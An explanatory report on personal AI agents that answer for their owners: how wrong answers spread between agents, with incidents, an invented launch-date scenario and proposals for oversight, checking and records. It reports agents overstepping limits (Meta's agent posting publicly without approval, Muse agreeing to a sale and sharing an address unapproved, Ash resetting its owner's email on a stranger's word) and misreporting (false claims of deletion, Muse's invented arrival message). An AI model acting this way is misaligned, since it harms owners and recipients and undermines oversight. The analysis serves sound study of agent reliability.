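# Personal AI agents that answer for their owners: how errors spread between agents and how they can be caught

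## Agents that answer for their owners, and how a mistake reaches others

A personal agent is an AI agent that one person, its owner, has customised, that has access to the owner's information, and that answers or acts in the owner's name. The owner can change or stop it. A recipient is any person or agent that gets an answer from it and may rely on that answer, such as a colleague, a stranger, or somebody else's agent.

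Personal AI agents became widely available in 2026. Meta launched one named Muse in September, and by October OpenAI had rolled out dots, a line of "always on" helpers that also work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that these agents, like ordinary chatbots, run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs its model in a loop, so it can take further steps while the user isn't looking.

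A difference that matters more for reliability is who sees a wrong answer. A chatbot's wrong answer appears on the screen of the person who asked, while a personal agent's goes to a recipient who often can't check it. The owner usually could check it, but may not know that anybody asked.

### How an agent puts an answer together

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own devices, is a convenient example because its configuration is ordinary text files. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a small group of OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. The paper's description of the setup shows where an agent's answers come from.

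On first launch, a file named BOOTSTRAP.md guides the owner through a short dialogue to choose the agent's name and personality and provide some basic facts about themselves. The results go into five other files, AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, TOOLS.md, IDENTITY.md and USER.md, which hold the persona, the operating instructions, the conventions for using tools and the owner's profile. OpenClaw inserts these files into the model's context (the text the model receives before it writes anything) on every turn. The model retains nothing between turns by itself, so that text must include anything specific to the owner.

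Long-term memory works the same way. MEMORY.md holds selected information worth keeping, and each day has a separate append-only log. A search tool finds passages in these files by meaning as well as by matching words. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw compresses it, but first prompts the agent to save anything important. What the agent saves at this step shapes many of its later answers. Saved details stay until someone edits them, and any others may be lost. The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe has no step that compares an old note with the document or conversation it came from.

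The agent can also rewrite all of these files, including its own operating instructions. Owners like this because they can correct an agent by talking to it. But a mistaken statement in a conversation can also end up in a file that shapes every later answer.

An OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default access all the files, credentials and services on that machine. An owner who runs it on a separate machine can give it less access, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and unrestricted use of the command line.

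A timer, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, makes the agent act without a prompt. By default it starts a turn every 30 minutes, with an instruction to follow a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed all-clear reply, which OpenClaw suppresses. Otherwise the agent may answer an email, run a script or message its owner. Owners can also schedule jobs for particular times, such as a briefing at seven every morning. These jobs can run in their own session and deliver the result to a chosen channel.

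Suppose a colleague emails a question. At the next heartbeat, the model receives the configuration files and the checklist, and calls the mail tool, which returns the colleague's message. The model searches the memory files, perhaps opens a document, writes a reply, and calls the mail tool again to send it. The owner has no part in this unless someone has built in an approval gate, where the agent must wait for the owner's consent before it sends or acts. In the February study, the agents answered emails they judged routine on their own and consulted their owners on Discord about those they judged odd or suspicious.

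Small gaps in the instructions had visible effects. One agent was told to check email and respond when appropriate, but nobody had specified when to stop, so it kept replying to messages it had already answered. Its owner first asked it to devise its own way of keeping track, and eventually limited it to unread mail. The repair took several days.

An agent that has no good answer can abstain instead of guessing, either by replying that it does not know or by referring the question to its owner. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. Agents at this level can carry out well-defined sub-tasks but cannot reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The same agents constantly asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone, but they did not reliably ask when they needed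 to.

This evidence has two limits. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough, and did not estimate how often they happen. They also ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting several people use one agent and against giving untrusted people a direct channel to it, so some of the failures could be discounted. The February set-up is still closer to the case of interest than the recommended one, because the purpose of a personal agent, in the sense used here, is to answer other people.

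### DigitalMe and the answers it keeps

Microsoft staff use a more limited version every day. *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes an agent that a team in the company's IT organisation built as a "digital twin" for employees. An employee imports a ready-made template, connects it to sources of knowledge and adapts it, mostly in plain language. DigitalMe then draws on the SharePoint sites (shared document stores) and Teams channels that the employee can use, and answers for the employee in Teams and Outlook. Each message opens with a label that identifies it as the agent's, and repeats the question it answers. DigitalMe does not yet have a long-term memory like OpenClaw's, though Microsoft is exploring one.

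The team first wanted DigitalMe for large training meetings in the Greater China region, where presenters could not keep up with questions in the chat. By Microsoft's count, it handled 158 questions in one 60-minute session, or about one every 23 seconds. No presenter could read each answer before it went out and still give the talk, even without approval fatigue (the loss of attention that follows many routine requests for approval).

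Microsoft also reports that around 90% of questions were "answered satisfactorily". It does not say who judged this, or whether the figure comes from the same session. If it does, about 16 of the 158 answers were unsatisfactory, though some of those may have been vague or incomplete rather than false. DigitalMe can also flag gaps in its knowledge for the employee to fill later, which amounts to abstaining if the agent also withholds its answer.

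Microsoft also reports that the team captured 100% of the questions and answers for reuse as FAQs, which it presents as a growing knowledge base. This figure is more worrying than the 90%, because the unsatisfactory answers were kept too unless someone removed them, and Microsoft mentions no such step. A poor answer given in the meeting reaches one attendee and anyone else following the chat, and the presenter is there to correct it. Putting it in an FAQ spreads it to people who were never in the meeting. If employees then connect the FAQ to their own agents as a source, those agents could repeat the mistake and cite the FAQ as support.

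### Five kinds of error

"Wrong answer" covers several different failures, and a check that catches one of them can miss the next.

The most familiar kind of mistake is an invented fact. A language model can produce a fluent reply even when its context doesn't contain the answer, so an agent asked for a supplier's delivery time may give one that isn't in any of the owner's files. Someone can catch this mistake by asking for the source, since there isn't one.

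Outdated memory is harder to catch because the agent correctly reports a note that was true when it was saved but no longer is. Asking the agent to cite its source does not help much, because the citation is genuine and matches the answer. Only the note's date or a newer document reveals the error. Cutting off the agent's access to a source also does not remove what the agent has already taken from it. Owners of OpenAI's dots can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but Sataua reports that this does not automatically delete the information the agent received earlier.

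An agent can also misread a source that is current and correct. It may mistake a draft budget for the approved one, or copy the date of a different project from the same page. Anyone with access to the document can see the mistake by comparing the answer with it, but most recipients outside the owner's organisation don't have access.

A fourth kind is a promise that the owner never approved or had no power to approve, such as accepting a price, agreeing to a meeting or granting an extension. Fact-checking cannot catch it, because the promise is neither true nor false when the agent sends it. A record of what the owner allowed would settle the matter, but the recipient normally cannot see one and may act on the promise anyway.

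The last kind of mistake is a false report that a task is done. Shapira and colleagues saw this in several cases, including some where agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. In a related case, a researcher who was not the owner gave an agent named Ash a secret (a made-up password), then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email and eventually proposed resetting the whole email account. It asked for confirmation, got it from the same researcher, and announced that the reset was complete. In fact, Ash had disabled its own email client without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Its owner lost a working email setup because Ash acted on the confirmation of someone with no authority over it. Someone has to check the mailbox to catch a false report like this, because reading the report more carefully won't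 reveal the error.

An agent can also do harm by giving true information to the wrong person. This is a breach of privacy rather than an error in the answer, but one message can contain both, as happened with Muse.

### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

In March 2026 an agent's answer exposed internal data at Meta. The fullest account is The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), which follows a report by The Information and adds statements from Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton.

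The incident at Meta began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used an internal AI agent, which Clayton compared to OpenClaw, to analyse the question. The agent should have shown its reply only to the engineer, but it posted the reply publicly on the forum without approval. It is not clear whether the engineer had planned to post the reply after seeing it. An employee followed the agent's advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest level of severity.

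Clayton said in the agent's defence that it had only answered, and that a person had changed the settings. Clayton added that the reply carried a disclaimer in its footer, that the employee's response in the thread showed they knew they were dealing with a bot, and that other checks by the engineer who acted would have prevented the trouble. In also saying that "no user data was mishandled", Clayton denied that people had misused their access but not that they had it.

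Even if all of this is right, it is not very reassuring, because the recipient knew from the label that the answer came from a machine and followed the advice anyway. The Verge's reporter observed that a human expert might have done more testing before sharing the advice. The engineer who had asked for the analysis was well placed to do that testing, but lost the chance when the agent posted without waiting. If owners should vouch for what their agents send, the failure started with that post, one step before the employee whom Clayton blames.

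Public evidence is limited. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the event to 18 March and gives the same outline, but it is based on The Verge's report, so it is not independent confirmation. The agent's advice is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent invented something, misread a document or relied on an old one.

### A keyboard sale through Muse

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. As an experiment, he let Meta's agent Muse handle his listings for the day. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reconstructed that evening's events from Robb's posts and a screenshot of Muse's message telling him about the sale.

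Muse accepted a buyer's low offer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's home address when the buyer asked. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply went out from Robb's account: "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try another day. Robb heard about the sale only late that night, and told Muse never again to agree to a pickup without checking with him.

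Muse made at least two errors of different kinds. If Robb's account is right, it promised a price and a pickup that he had not approved. It also invented a fact in the 9:27 message, which probably did the most harm to the buyer, who stayed another eleven minutes. The address was correct, but people were alarmed that Muse gave it to a stranger. The apology also went out in Robb's name before he knew what it was for.

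Meta disputes the general pattern, though not quite this case. It says Muse checks with users before sensitive actions, which amounts to an approval gate. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in similar reports Meta had investigated, Muse was following direct instructions and "correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. Meta later discussed the episode with him, Sataua reports, and he and the buyer made amends.

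Neither journalist cites the trace, which is the stored sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. It would help settle who is right by showing whether Muse asked Robb a question before it sent the address, and what he replied. The times above come from Muse's own message to Robb. They are specific, and the message is unflattering to Muse, which makes it more credible. But it is still an agent's report about its own conduct, and Shapira and colleagues found that such reports contradicted the facts in several of their cases.

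### A launch date that travels

At Meta and in Robb's sale, an agent gave a wrong answer directly to a person, who acted on it and soon discovered the mistake. Agents also talk to one another. Moltbook, a social platform that admits only AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. In some of the cases that Shapira and colleagues document, one agent passed unsafe practices or libellous claims to another. The following invented example shows what changes when the recipient is also an agent.

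Ana runs a product team. Ben organises the launch event, Carla deals with the press, and Dev with suppliers. Each of the four has a personal agent, and no agent can open another owner's files. In January Ana's agent saved a note that the launch was on 14 March. In February the team moved the launch to 18 April. Ana changed the date in the team's plan, but the old note stayed in her agent's memory.

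Ben's agent now asks Ana's agent for the launch date. Ana's agent searches its memory, finds the January note and answers 14 March. Ben's agent books a venue for that day, pays a deposit, and sends the date to Carla's agent and Dev's agent. Carla's agent puts 14 March into an invitation to journalists, and Dev's agent gives the date to a caterer who asks. Ana is the only person who would spot the mistake immediately, and she has seen none of these messages.

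Each time an agent passes the claim to another agent, the claim makes one hop. The date makes one hop from Ana's agent to Ben's, and a second from Ben's agent to Carla's and to Dev's. A recipient agent adopts a claim when it repeats the claim or uses it as a premise. Ben's agent adopted the date by booking a room based on it, and Carla's by writing it into the invitation. If Dev's agent had replied that Ben's agent gives 14 March but the team's plan has 18 April, it would have mentioned the date without adopting it. Error propagation is the adoption of a wrong claim by agents or people other than the agent that first made it.

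Suppose Carla doubts the date and asks Ben's and Dev's agents. Both answer 14 March, as her own agent did. All three got the date from the same note, so their agreement doesn't confirm it, though to Carla it will look as if it does. Errors that several agents make together because they share a model, a source or each other's messages are called correlated errors, and counting the agents that agree does not protect against them.

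Carla lacks the date's provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. Her agent's trace goes back only as far as Ben's agent, and Ben's goes back to Ana's agent. Only Ana's trace contains the search that found the January note, and Ana has no reason to look at it until somebody complains. Finding the agent and the step where a failure began is called attribution, and in this case it requires records that belong to three different people.

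When the complaint comes, Ana can correct the note in a few seconds, and her agent will then give 18 April to anyone who asks. But the venue is still booked for 14 March, the journalists still have their invitation, and the other three agents will keep giving the old date until someone tells each agent or its owner that it was wrong.

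## Five views on how to keep the answers reliable

Ana's old launch date reached four agents before anyone could object. People who build, use or study AI agents propose different fixes. Some would hold Ana responsible for whatever her agent tells others. Others would improve the agent and narrow its job, have other agents check it, build records that pass from one owner to the next, or require a person to see each message before the agent sends it. Most of them write about AI agents in general, and several hold parts of more than one view.

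### The owner answers for the agent

Every, a company that publishes newsletters and builds AI tools, gave each employee an OpenClaw agent. In Every's *Transcript* of a podcast about the experiment, chief executive Dan Shipper, chief operating officer Brandon Gell and head of platform Willie Williams make a case for relying on owners. They argue that an agent gradually takes on its owner's speciality. Colleagues take questions about growth to Montaigne, which belongs to Austin, the head of growth. They take bugs in the document editor Proof to Shipper's agent, R2C2.

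Williams says Austin stands behind the revenue figures that Montaigne reports. Anthropic generally stands behind its model Claude, but not behind Claude's recipe for chocolate chip cookies. Shipper compares a public mistake by R2C2 to watching his own child do something wrong. He says he feels responsible because the agent is his, not because it is his job.

This can work even if the agent doesn't care about its reputation, because the owner is the one embarrassed and can correct the memory files or take a task away from the agent. It can work between strangers too. The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building gave the bad rating to Robb rather than to Muse, and Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup without asking him. But the owner has to hear about the mistake, which is one reason it matters that Every has colleagues question each other's agents in public.

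The owner also has to know the right answer or be able to find it. Gell once asked R2C2 how to make a Proof document read-only, so as not to bother Shipper. Shipper said he didn't know how to do it either and would have asked R2C2 himself. This saved Shipper an interruption, but it also left him responsible for an answer he could not have judged at a glance.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a legal parallel to the argument. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website answered that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt relied on that answer and bought two full-price flights. Air Canada then refused the refund because its actual policy excluded claims made after travel.

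Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including chatbots. It also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page on its website that gave the correct rule. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the first argument "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

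How far this applies is uncertain. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, but Ana may not owe Ben one. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the decision does not settle whether an owner who had taken such care would be liable. A recipient who can see a label saying that an AI wrote the message might also struggle to show that relying on the message was reasonable.

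Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) likewise interprets Ferguson as saying that when a business gives software the power to act, the software does not become responsible for what goes wrong.

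These were spoken remarks, and the agency's written position is more cautious. Earlier in 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on AI and invited comments until 31 July. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a wrong output does not necessarily break Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A company can still deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely its system is to be wrong, or by designing it to pursue aims that users would not expect. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question of who is liable to consumers as "wide open". All of this concerns companies and their customers, so it gives little guidance on two colleagues whose agents exchanged a wrong date.

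Leaving things to the owner also raises a more general doubt. Lawyers and economists usually address the problems that arise when one party acts for another with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that these may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Someone at Every could answer that the incentive acts on Austin, who responds to it as a person ordinarily would. That is fair, but Austin's agent can give many answers before Austin has reacted to one.

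### Better models, narrower tasks and less supervision

Gell hopes that technical progress will solve at least some of these problems. Every's agents often post in group conversations when they have nothing useful to add, even when told not to. Gell expects that "the models will just get better and solve this".

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Avatar Intelligence* that more capable models will still need technical control, and they do not predict that better models will remove most errors. They object to how much time and effort supervision takes. Someone who hands a research task to an agent no longer has to find and summarise the documents, but still has to clear up ambiguous goals, correct misreadings and judge whether the result is good enough. If this takes as long as doing the research would have, the agent has been of little use.

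To make this cost visible, they propose a score called the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP

Here U is the value the agent delivers to its user, minus its running costs, scaled between −1 and 1. P is the human effort of supervising the agent, divided by the effort of doing the task without one. Supervision effort includes how often the person intervenes, how long they spend supervising, how hard the decisions are, and the burden of auditing and accounting for the result. At P = 1, the agent saves its user no effort. The weight λ sets how much P counts against the agent.

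As an invented example, suppose that an agent answering alone has U = 0.6 and P = 0.1. If its owner approves every message, fewer errors get out and U rises to 0.8, but P rises to 0.5. Approval adds 0.2 to the value and 0.4 to the effort, so it improves the score only if λ is below 0.5. At λ = 1, the agent scores 0.5 alone and 0.3 with approval. At λ = 0.25, it scores 0.575 alone and 0.675 with approval. Wu and colleagues do not fix λ, so owners must decide how much weight to give their own attention before they can use the index to choose how much to supervise.

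The index counts the value to the user and the work of supervising the agent, but it leaves out the effect on the recipient. The deposit that Ben's agent paid for the wrong day would lower the score of Ana's agent only if Ana counted Ben's loss as her own. This omission hardly matters for a tool whose output only its user sees, but a personal agent spends much of its time answering other people.

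The other half of the proposal limits what an agent decides alone. Wu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, from an assistant that automates fragments of a task to one that runs a whole area of the owner's affairs. At the second-highest level, the agent makes routine decisions and a person steps in at a few chosen checkpoints. At the highest, people mostly audit decisions afterwards, settle disputes and change the rules. The same agent can have different levels of independence in different areas, and the owner can take back authority at any level.

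One of their examples closely resembles Ana's situation. Engineers find a defect that blocks a release, while the launch calendar and the sales brief still give today as the release date. An agent acting for the project manager could postpone the internal launch, update the shared schedule and notify the teams that were relying on the old date. It could not overrule the engineers or change what the sales team had promised a customer. It would return those decisions to the people with authority to make them.

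Giving an agent a narrow job can rule out some errors. If Ana's agent could take dates only from the team's current plan, the January note could not have misled it. That limit would not stop the agent from misreading the plan. For the failures that remain, Wu and colleagues suggest holding back customers' fees until someone verifies the work, requiring deposits from the companies that provide agents, and using insurance to compensate users for specified losses. They acknowledge that money would not undo every harm, and they would keep the technical controls.

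### Agents that check other agents

DigitalMe answered 158 questions in an hour while the presenter was talking. Checking answers at that rate will probably require another program. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for how agents should hand tasks to one another, describes human expertise as a possible bottleneck. People stop detecting errors reliably when they have to read long records of an agent's reasoning and keep switching between contexts.

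Gell cites an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine business. He says Claude made poor decisions alone, and the business began to make a profit once a second agent, acting as "boss," had to approve Claude's plans. Gell gave no figures, and profit is only loosely related to whether an agent's answers are true. A boss agent could also stop unhelpful messages before they go out, but Gell calls the arrangement expensive and expects that a single better model will eventually do the judging itself.

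Tomašev and colleagues set out several ways to check a result without the owner reading it. The recipient can test it directly, as programmers test code, or hire a specialised auditing agent. Some computations come with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Several agents can also judge the same result, with a reward for those that side with the majority. The researchers advise splitting work that is hard to check into smaller parts until each part can be tested. A launch date is easy to test if the checker can open the current plan, but a colleague's opinion of a supplier is not.

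Tomašev and colleagues apply the same thinking to the agent that receives a request. Organisation theorists call the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them the "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues worry that this zone is very wide for AI agents, because a model complies with any request that doesn't break a firm rule. In a chain of such agents, each would pass a mistake along as an "unthinking router". They want agents to notice when a request looks harmless but doesn't make sense in its context, and then to question the sender or ask for a person. Ben's agent could have asked why the January date differed from the plan, if it had been able to see the plan.

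### Shared identities, records and reputations

Checking each step doesn't show anyone the whole path, which was Carla's problem with the launch date. A person can't reasonably audit an agent they have never heard of, several steps away. Tomašev and colleagues call the result an "accountability vacuum".

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want anyone who deals with an agent to be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what it is doing. The agent would carry credentials for this, and they could also describe its limits.

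In one of their examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses. The agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and gives it access to every record, including a video assessment that it cannot process. The agent's diagnosis includes a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, but the doctor overlooks the caveat. If the portal had been given information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a human review the video. Like Meta's footer disclaimer, the caveat depended on a busy person reading it and acting on it.

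Tomašev and colleagues add responsibility and reputation. If Ana's agent gives a task to Ben's and Ben's passes part of it to Carla's, Ben's side would be responsible to Ana's for the whole task, including Carla's part, and would have to seek redress from Carla's side. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom. At set points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person who started it to renew the agent's authority.

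At Every, an agent's reputation is what coworkers remember from watching it work. Tomašev and colleagues want to record reputations so that strangers can use them too. An agent's record would list its past tasks and their outcomes, or collect signed statements from others about what it does well. An agent with a good record would get more freedom, and one with a bad record would lose future work. They acknowledge some of the weaknesses. An agent could build a flattering record by accepting only easy tasks, or one operator could create many agents to manipulate the ratings.

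Owners may have a selfish reason to let their agents disclose whom they act for, because many websites block AI agents together with malicious bots. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose that agents declare their purpose and the person who authorised them. In return, platforms would generally let the agents do what that person is entitled to do.

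Identity would help most with promises that the owner never approved. A seller's agent that wasn't authorized to agree to a pickup could not present itself as authorized. But Ana's agent was hers, and she had presumably allowed it to answer questions about the launch, so every credential would have been valid even though the date was wrong.

### No unsupervised action where others rely on the answer

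In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At the next three, it chooses which part of a program runs next, then which tool to use and how, and then whether to keep going. At the top level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose developing systems at the top level because they argue that risk to people rises with each piece of control the user gives up, and they find no clear benefit at that level to justify the risk.

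This is because, in their account, language models can produce false statements that look correct. If a model only writes text, a reader sees the false statement. If it can use tools, the false statement may lead it to pick the wrong one. An agent that takes many steps can build each step on the last mistake, and one that writes its own code has no fixed limit on where the mistake can lead. Trust makes this worse, because people are more likely to believe a system's mistakes if it is usually right. By that reasoning, an agent with a good record could be more dangerous when it is wrong than one that everybody double-checks.

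Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues want someone always to be able to say no. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, though how the benefits of these systems compare with their risks depends on the task and on what the human does.

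The ban covers only part of the problem. An OpenClaw agent with unrestricted use of the command line can write and run code, so it is at or near the top level. Ana's agent did harm without that power, by searching its notes and sending a message. The reasoning about compounding mistakes and misplaced trust still applies to it, and someone who accepts that reasoning could extend the ban to any agent whose answers other people depend on.

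OpenClaw's own advice against sharing an agent or opening it to untrusted people comes closer to such a rule. The advice is meant to prevent manipulation rather than errors from old notes, but following it strictly would also expose fewer people to a wrong answer. Every considered letting only the owner message an agent. Williams agreed that this was much more secure, but thought it would remove most of an agent's usefulness to a group.

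A milder rule would let the agent draft answers but have a person send them. Tomašev and colleagues support something like it for certain tasks. They class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and they want stricter limits on irreversible actions. They also warn that too many requests would cause approval fatigue.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on a few factual questions, the first of which is whether errors spread or die out. If most recipients ignore or correct a wrong claim, it disappears after a hop or two and an occasional unsupervised mistake does little harm, which would favour Wu and colleagues' view. If each agent that adopts a wrong claim passes it on, on average, to more than one other that also adopts it, the number of agents holding it grows until few are left to reach. Mistakes would then usually compound,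 as Mitchell and colleagues worry, and an owner's correction would usually come too late. At Every, one agent can write up a new skill and send it round, and soon five agents have it, so an outdated fact could spread the same way.

Light supervision also requires an agent to recognise when it needs clarification or more authority, as Wu and colleagues expect it to. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If this is true, an agent shouldn't rely on its own doubts to determine when to consult its owner. The owner would instead have to set checkpoints by type of action, such as every payment or message to an outsider.

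Approval before sending depends on owners spotting a wrong answer among many right ones, and Every's argument depends on them finding out afterwards and caring. If owners rarely notice errors, making them responsible mainly decides who gets the blame. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation keeps a person in the chain to absorb liability even though that person has no real control over the outcome.

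Having agents check each other works only if their mistakes are reasonably independent. If two checkers each miss one wrong date in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both look the date up in the same January note, the second adds nothing and one in ten still gets through. Tomašev and colleagues see the same danger on a larger scale, where many agents run on a few models and fail together. Advocates of agent checks therefore have to explain what the checker can detect that the first agent couldn't.

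The last question is whether anyone can reconstruct the path an answer took through several owners' agents. Reputation systems depend on this, since a bad answer should count against the agent that introduced it, not the one that passed it on. Insurance and legal claims depend on it too. Reconstructing the path is technically difficult, and owners may not want to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent in the middle of a chain may not wish to reveal its supplier to its client. Ana, for example, might well refuse to open her agent's memory to Carla just to trace a date.

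### Which views fit together

Owner responsibility is compatible with nearly all the other proposals, because it determines who must put a mistake right but not how to prevent it. It fits most closely with a shared record. Ferguson said that companies can't blame the tool, and added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits the system enforced.

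Records would also improve agents' checks on each other by showing when several matching answers, like the ones Carla got, all come from a single old note.

Mitchell and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both groups want people to keep control over decisions that matter, and both would accept an agent that does limited work and stops at certain points. Ana's agent could answer Ben from the current plan without asking her, because Ben is a colleague and can check with Ana if something looks odd. Dev's agent would need Dev's consent before giving the caterer a date, because the caterer can't check the date and will spend money based on it. This arrangement draws on both papers and would also allow a second agent to compare outgoing dates with the plan.

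They do conflict over the highest level in *Avatar Intelligence*, where an agent runs a whole area and people look only afterwards. Anyone who holds that a person must see an answer before others rely on it has to reject that level, even for an agent with an excellent record. That requirement also means giving up uses like DigitalMe's training sessions, or accepting far fewer answers in them.

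## When an error spreads and when it dies out

Ana's wrong launch date would have done little harm if it had stopped at Ben's agent. Whether an error stops or spreads can partly be calculated. The easiest case is a chain, where each agent passes its result to the next and nobody corrects anything.

### Ten agents in a row

If each agent in a chain gets its own step right 98% of the time, and the agents' errors are independent, the chance that two agents in a row are both right is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The chance that ten agents are all right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one result in five contains an error somewhere. With 34 agents, the chance that all are right falls to about 50%.

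Real chains do not always decay this steadily. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed short work briefs through six agents in turn. Each brief held twelve invented facts, such as a deadline or the name of a ticket's owner. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to rewrite the whole brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in every message format tested. In the format that lost most, a plain list of labels and values, the loss happened when the first agent turned the prose into a list, and the later agents copied the list almost perfectly. If every hop had lost 2.7%, only about 85% of the facts would have survived.

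A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. The task also matters. Zeng's agents only had to copy, but Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such collapses to stages that transform the material. Personal agents copy material when they forward a launch date, and transform it when they summarise a month of email about the launch.

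Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. In the small model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third hop. Three hops later, the false name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The true name survived about as often in unaltered copies of the same chains. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage. No agent could have spotted the false name from the message, because nothing else in the brief contradicted it. "The launch is on 14 March" is the same sort of error, and a stronger model would presumably pass it on even more reliably.

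### Counting the agents that pass it on

In a chain, each agent has one recipient. A personal agent may have dozens, so it matters how many further agents each mistaken agent brings over. Epidemiologists ask the same about diseases, and call the average number of people whom one infected person infects the reproduction number, R. For a wrong claim passing between agents, a simple version is:

R = k · a · (1 − c)

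Here k is the number of agents that receive the claim from one agent that holds it, a is the chance that a recipient adopts it, and c is the fraction of adopters that somebody corrects before they pass it on. Ben's agent sent the March date to two agents. Both adopted it and nobody corrected either, so for that hop k was 2, a was 1, c was 0 and R was 2.

Now suppose each agent tells four others and half of them adopt the claim, so k = 4 and a = 0.5. Each agent that passes the error on then produces two adopters on average. If somebody corrects 60% of adopters before they repeat the error, R is 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first agent leads to an average of 0.8 others that pass the error on, those lead to 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. The total, counting the first agent, is 1/(1 − R), or five agents. About six more adopt the error but are corrected in time.

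If somebody corrects only 40% of adopters, R is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, and each round is larger than the one before. Growth is slow at first, with about six new holders at the tenth hop and about 38 at the twentieth. The error can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents. The two cases differ by the correction of one adopter in five, and the dividing line is at c = 0.5, where R is exactly 1. Small changes matter even below that line, since an R of 0.9 gives ten holders in all and an R of 0.95 gives twenty.

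An R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, because the first few recipients may all happen to reject the claim. Rovira (2026) works this out for rumours in *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation*. The early spread is a branching process, meaning that each holder independently produces a random number of new holders. If a holder has N contacts and each becomes a spreader with probability p, then R = Np. The rumour certainly dies out if R is 1 or less. Above 1, the chance s that it dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of:

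s = (1 − p + ps)ᴺ

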